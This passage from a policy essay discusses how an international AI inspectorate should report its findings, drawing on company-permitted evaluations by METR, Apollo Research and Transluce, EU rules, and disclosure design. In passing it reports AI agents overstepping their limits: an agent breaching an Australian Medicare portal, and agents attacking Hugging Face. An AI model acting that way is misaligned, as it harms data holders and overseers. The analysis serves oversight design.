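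The draft would slow this progress by banning the relevant research, but it warns that a single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The inspectorate's head could therefore lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change.

Each change would make the statistics harder to compare from year to year. Suppose inspectors complete all required checks at 180 of 200 sites, or 90%. The Council then lowers the limit, which raises the number of covered sites to 600, and the next year inspectors complete all checks at 300 of them. Their score falls to 50%, although they completed the checks at 120 more sites than the year before.

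For at least one year after such a change, the inspectorate should calculate its results under both the old rules and the new. If inspectors still completed all checks at 180 of the original 200 sites, readers would know that standards there had held and that the inspectorate had not yet expanded fast enough to cover the added sites. If the figure for the original sites had fallen to 120, the inspectorate would have covered added sites partly by cutting checks at the original ones.

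Testers should also repeat some of the previous year's blind tests, so that readers can see whether the inspectors have improved, and add new ones based on the latest ways to disguise a training run. If inspectors found 90% of the old violations but only 30% of the new ones, they would be falling behind current methods of disguise, even if they had improved at detecting last year's.

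## Who should see an AI inspectorate's reports, and who may cut them?

An AI inspectorate should publish the figures on its own performance on a fixed date and send the details to governments. Someone other than the company or state under inspection should settle disputes over cuts to its reports. AI companies already let outside assessors in and let them publish, but mostly keep control over what is cut.

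### What outside assessors may publish today

Since October 2026, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they have access similar to that of employees, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

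OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain their terms in more detail.

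| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the company can cut | Sensitive material in predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can reveal about cuts | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

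Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results, a further limit that is close to a veto. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the only readers outside Transluce who are guaranteed the full text belong to the organisation being assessed.

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony against it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can at least tell readers so.

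### How much difference the cuts make

A company without a veto can still remove important evidence from a report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

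Cuts can also change the impression a number gives. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, especially as Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the figure was.

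The public learned about this because METR had read both versions and could write about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Member states' speeches about the SIR seldom offer this kind of outsider's judgement on whether the public part is a fair account of the whole.

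Assessors can also report on the conditions they work under, as Apollo Research has done. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its programme, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but because Apollo complained months before the final report, they already know to ask how much the assessors saw.

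Critics raised related problems in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

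### What companies must tell the EU and the White House's auditors

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets separate rules for what the regulator and the public see. Companies that choose to sign the safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each of their most powerful models. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. Each report is normally due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market.

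The public gets less, because companies must publish summaries of the two documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can compare the full and public versions, much as METR did at Anthropic. But the code sets duties for companies, so it does not require the AI Office to report how thoroughly it reads what they send.

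Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Little is known about what the auditors will report, or to whom. OpenAI describes its four assessors as part of meeting its commitment under the accord, so some of the auditors may work on terms like those in the table.

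### What a treaty would change

All these assessors work by invitation, so the company negotiates their scope and can refuse more access. A treaty inspectorate would have a legal right to enter sites, and its staff would answer to the member states. Governments would receive its findings even if the inspected company disliked them. The IAEA's model agreement, for example, has no provision that lets an inspected state strike passages from the SIR before other governments read it.

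The treaty bodies are more open in some respects, but not in all. METR publishes its assessment of a named company, including how much that company cut, while the IAEA withholds the names of states that closed off parts of their facilities. An AI treaty that copied the nuclear rules could leave the public knowing less than it does now.

An AI inspectorate would also have the problem that inspected parties can reject its inspectors. Each Transluce employee who works on OpenAI's premises needs the company's approval, and the company can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States can similarly reject IAEA inspectors, and Iran has barred several of the most experienced. An AI inspectorate should therefore publish how many inspectors each party rejects.

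### Four ways to circulate the report

If an inspectorate does poor work and reports this honestly, anyone who sees the figures can notice. But if it records checks as complete when they were not, a reader needs site-by-site results or the underlying records to notice.

| Design | Who could notice poor work, honestly reported | Who could notice false records | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public report | Anyone | Operators, if the report covers their own sites | Little, because the authors leave out sensitive material |
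| Public part with a restricted annex | Anyone, from the main figures | Governments that know what happened at their own sites | Results for each site |
| Full report to member states only | Member states | The same governments | The whole report |
| Fuller report to a board or cleared panel | The board or panel | The same readers, if they can open the original records | Security flaws and technical details, from few copies |

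A single public report reaches the most readers but probably contains the least, since the inspectorate must assume that thieves and violators will read it. Its great advantage is that experts can criticise it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well. If they also publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to pick friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that this has limits. METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its own report on an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face.

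An inspectorate can use a restricted annex to give governments details that the public does not get. The IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report in effect works this way, but its public part has few figures on the inspectors' own work. An AI inspectorate could publish its performance figures and keep only the details of particular sites for the annex.

If only member states get the report, each has to be willing and able to criticise it. Some will lack the experts to do so. Others may keep quiet because their own record is poor, or because they want a favour from the government their criticism would embarrass.

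More copies also mean more chances of a leak. If each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* governments does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 governments, 30% for 35 and 85% for 190. But real leaks depend on more than the number of copies. At least five of the IAEA's annual reports have reached the public in full, while no VIR seems to have leaked, even though the OPCW has 193 members.

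A small board is less likely to leak, but its members may share a reason to keep quiet. Suppose two governments host most of the world's large data centres and dominate the board. If inspectors completed only 40% of their checks at military sites in both countries, both governments might prefer not to raise the shortfall.

A panel of outside experts with security clearances could be more independent. They could read everything, including the original records, and publish an opinion on whether the public part is fair. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that this can work, at least with a company that agrees to it. The panel would need to be free to choose its own questions and publish disagreements without permission. Governments should not be able to dismiss a member for an unwelcome opinion.

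The panel would also be a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses. A panel with the secrets of every leading AI company would attract more capable attackers, so its members should read the most sensitive records at the inspected sites and take no copies.

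These designs can be combined. The inspectorate could publish its performance figures, send an annex to all member states and let a panel read the rest. It could also give each inspected company or state the full text about itself, so that mistakes could be corrected. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report, and METR then published one report on all four, after the companies had approved what it could disclose. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

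### Who decides on a cut?

An inspected company should be able to propose cuts to a report because it knows best which details would help its rivals. But someone else should approve them, since the company may also want to remove details that would embarrass it. At Anthropic, the company both proposes and approves the cuts.

A treaty could list the permitted reasons for a cut and require the company to name one each time. If the inspectorate disagreed, the panel would decide within a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and the disputed passage would stay out of the report until then. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is better than no appeal, but the final decision remains within OpenAI.

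The inspectorate's managers might want to remove a paragraph about their own mistakes, so they would also need limits on what they can cut. Apollo Research's rule that OpenAI cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable would suit them too.

Each report should also list its cuts, giving the subject of each, the reason for it, who asked for it, and whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it read the original and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons given. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. Such a list can't always be complete. METR found some of the cuts to its October assessment hard to describe without revealing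 what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### Release by vote or by default

The IAEA's Board has to agree before the Agency publishes even the short Safeguards Statement. An AI inspectorate could instead publish on a fixed date unless its governing body voted to stop it.

The difference would matter most in a body that decides by consensus. If the council in Scher and colleagues' draft had to approve each report, either the United States or China could block it alone. If reports came out automatically and the council could stop them only by consensus, both governments would have to agree to hide the results.

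The two might still agree to hide a result that embarrassed both. But one rival could use automatic release to expose the other's secrets. The treaty should therefore list what the inspectorate publishes automatically, such as completed checks, delays and refusals. Publishing anything else would require the consent of the company or state concerned.

A fixed release date also prevents governments from obstructing a report by delaying it. When release needs a vote, a government that dislikes a report can ask for more time to study it without having to argue for secrecy in public.

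### How long should secrecy last?

Secrecy at the OPCW has no time limit by default, so someone has to act to lift it. If it had an expiry date, anyone who wanted to keep the information secret would have to request an extension and give a reason.

No single period would suit everything in an AI report. Training methods lose their value quickly as rivals discover them or find better ones, so two or three years might be enough. A dangerous model does not become safe with age, and it may become easier to misuse as the chips that run it get cheaper. The inspectorate could set the period by type of content:

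| Content | Main harm if it gets out | Who should see it | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy could run the model | Nobody, through a report | Never |
| Training methods | Rivals could build stronger models sooner | The panel, as far as it needs them | After two or three years |
| Security flaws | Thieves or violators could use them | The panel and whoever must fix them | Once fixed, or on a final date |
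| Locations of sites | Attackers could find them | Member states | When the site closes, unless already public |
| Refusals of access | Embarrassment | Everyone | At once |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Readers can judge the inspectors without seeing the weights, but they need to know whether the inspectors confirmed that the model they tested was the one the company was using.

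Details of training methods are the hardest case. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's October assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects the company's business, but there is also a safety argument for doing so, since an agreement might be meant to prevent that acceleration. If the agreement limits how fast AI can improve AI, the best evidence of a violation may be the most dangerous information to publish. An agreement that limits chips largely avoids this problem, because reporting how many chip counts were completed reveals nothing about how to train a model.

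The inspectorate can publish how many security flaws inspectors found, how serious they were and how long they went unfixed, without explaining the flaws themselves. The final date keeps a company from leaving a flaw unfixed for years because the repair is expensive.

Member states need to know where declared sites are so they can tell whether a building that worries them is already under inspection. Keeping the locations of the largest sites secret would achieve little, since satellites can usually find them, but secrecy is more useful for small or military sites. The public needs only the number of sites in each country and the share that inspectors visited.

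### When there are only a few companies

The IAEA can report that three states restricted access without naming them, and readers have to guess among more than 180. The White House deadline covers only six companies, and METR's pilot covered four. If an AI inspectorate reported one refusal among four companies, all four would come under suspicion, and the three that had cooperated would soon say so, which would identify the fourth.

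Even totals that look harmless can give a company away. Suppose an agreement has two member states, and inspectors missed 30 checks in a year:

| Checks missed | Commercial sites | Military sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| State B | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

State B wants to hide the 6. If the inspectorate leaves out only that number, a reader can recover it by subtracting 9 from 15. If it also leaves out the 9 beside it, the reader can recover the 9 from the first column by subtracting 12 from 21, and then work out the 6. To protect one number, the inspectorate has to remove all four and print only the totals.

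Percentages have the same weakness. If a category contains six sites and inspectors completed all checks at 83% of them, they left checks unfinished at exactly one. Changes from year to year can reveal just as much. If the number of inspected companies rises from five to six and refusals rise from none to four, readers will suspect the new company.

Statistical offices have standard remedies, but these work poorly with such small groups. The inspectorate could add a small random error to each figure, but an error of two or three would make a count of four useless. It could combine three years of results, which would hide the year a problem arose but delay reporting it. It could give a range, such as "one to five refusals", which would hide the exact count but not the identity of a company that is the only one in its category.

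It would be better for the inspectorate to publish more about its own performance and less about the companies it inspects. Results from blind tests are the best example, because if inspectors miss a violation that testers planted at a company's site, the inspectors are at fault and the company is not. The inspectorate could also report how long it takes to analyse data and how many conclusions reviewers changed, although breaking these figures down by site could point to a company.

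The parties might as well agree from the start that reports will name any company that refuses access and include its explanation beside the refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI already let assessors publish reports about them by name, and Apollo Research has complained publicly about its access. With so few companies, anonymity would only briefly protect the one that refused, and it would leave the others under suspicion.

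### Notices between annual reports

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

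An annual report would have been even slower. A report covering June 2026 would reach governments in the spring of 2027 on the IAEA's timetable, and the public in late November 2027 on the timetable of the OPCW's latest annual report. Until then, the government responsible for the portal could not look for other damage or warn people whose records might be affected.

The EU's code has much shorter deadlines for serious incidents. A company must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Until the problem is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks.

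These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they do not help if it fails to notice. Inspectors who monitor a data centre might see signs of a breach that the operator has missed. They should be required to report these signs without waiting for the company to confirm them.

The first notice should go to the affected government, whether or not it is a member. In the Medicare case, Australia was the victim, but it might not belong to an agreement that began with the United States and China, and would then have no right even to the members' version of the annual report. Member states could receive the notice at the same time as the affected government, and the public a few weeks later, once the operator had fixed the vulnerability.

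Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken report that one government's AI had attacked a rival government could do serious harm. The inspectorate could reduce this danger by limiting the first notice to what it has observed and what it does not yet know, and by addressing blame later. It should also correct mistakes as prominently as it announced them, and count false alarms in its annual report.

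The same duty should apply to the inspectorate's own failures, such as a long gap in monitoring or the theft of a company's data. METR published its account of the March and May incidents at the end of August. Since it found no sign that attackers had reached anything sensitive, the wait probably did no harm. But if attackers stole a company's training methods from an inspectorate, the company would need to know within days, and the other parties would have to decide whether to keep sending the inspectorate their secrets.
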